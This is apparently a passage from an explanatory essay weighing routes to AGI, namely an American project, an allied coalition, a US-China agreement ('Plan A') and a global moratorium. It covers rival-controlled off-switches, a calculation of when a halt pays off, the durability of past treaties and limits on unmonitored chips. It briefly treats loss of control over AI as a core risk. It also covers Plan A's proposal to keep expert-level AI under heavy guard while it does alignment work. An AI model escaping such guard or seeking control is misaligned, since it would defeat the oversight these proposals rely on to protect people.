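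An agreement can also limit what a country gains by leaving. Kokotajlo suggests that each country let its rival control the off-switches for computers built after the deal, or put new data centres in third countries. 80,000 Hours gives the example of American sites in Mongolia and Chinese sites in Canada, which the rival could destroy without attacking the owner's territory. If each side disabled or destroyed the other's new computers, both would fall back to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, though they would keep any better algorithms.

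### What a coalition project inherits

A coalition project has to meet requirements from both lists. It has to stay ahead of China, avoid war and hold its members together. If the chance of holding them together is 90%, this extra step cuts the overall chance of success by a tenth. The coalition makes up for this if it raises the chance of another step from 72% to 80%, for instance because its members supply the chips that keep it ahead.

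Forethought expects a coalition to have a larger lead and more legitimacy than an American project, and to place stronger limits on any one country. But a coalition would probably be more bureaucratic and harder to secure. It would also still exclude China, which is the most dangerous problem with the single-actor route.

Whether the United States would join an international project depends on how much its leaders expect AI to matter. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, the main attraction is sharing costs, since Forethought thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If they expect an intelligence explosion, the stakes are much higher for everyone, and allies might threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China or build an "Airbus for AGI" of their own. Forethought thinks leaders are more likely to hold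 the first view, but that an international project is more likely if they hold the second. A coalition is therefore a better choice than an American project mainly if allies organise early, while the United States still needs them.

### Would a moratorium be better than either?

Barnett and Scher think a global halt is better than either route. They rate the risks of lost control, misuse and war as low under a halt, and the risk of a bad lock-in as medium. The objection to both AGI routes is that they could end in disaster if alignment turns out to be hard, so neither makes sense unless alignment is very likely to be easy.

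A simple calculation supports this. Let *e* be the chance that AGI goes well without a halt, and *h* the chance that a halt lasts until researchers have solved alignment. If a halt collapses, the race resumes under worse conditions, with a chance *f* that AGI goes well. Assuming that a successful halt leads to a good outcome, the halt is the better choice when

*h* + (1 − *h*)*f* > *e*, which simplifies to *h* > (*e* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

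Suppose a collapse reduces the chance of success by a third. If *e* is 20%, a halt is worth trying when it has more than an 8% chance of lasting long enough. That chance must exceed 25% if *e* is 50%, and 75% if *e* is 90%.

Supporters of Plan A reply that *h* may be very low, because agreements break down. Astral Codex Ten cites the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The treaties lasted for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran deal after less than three years. If a halt has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty.

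A long halt would also have to keep lowering its limit on unmonitored chips as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s and accept that it would need to be cut to a third each year. At that rate it would fall to one H100 after about two and a half years, and soon after to less than many home computers contain. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so a long halt would depend heavily on their proposed restrictions on research.

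Plan A would instead use the time to have AI work on alignment. The two countries would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and keep it under heavy guard while it does this work. Around 2040 they would hand the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, to AI they had come to trust. In a discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, one participant calls handing over control that soon abhorrent and asks why campaigners don't push for a shutdown. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, a Plan A co-author concedes that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

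Much of this dispute depends on whether alignment research needs more capable AI. Parikh thinks a moratorium works best if the research can progress without it. If it can't, a complete halt could leave researchers stuck while the agreement slowly weakened, and governments would have to allow some closely supervised development, in a joint laboratory or in several monitored ones. Both a halt and a supervised slowdown need a deal between the United States and China before anyone builds AGI, and an American race for sole control would make that deal harder to reach.
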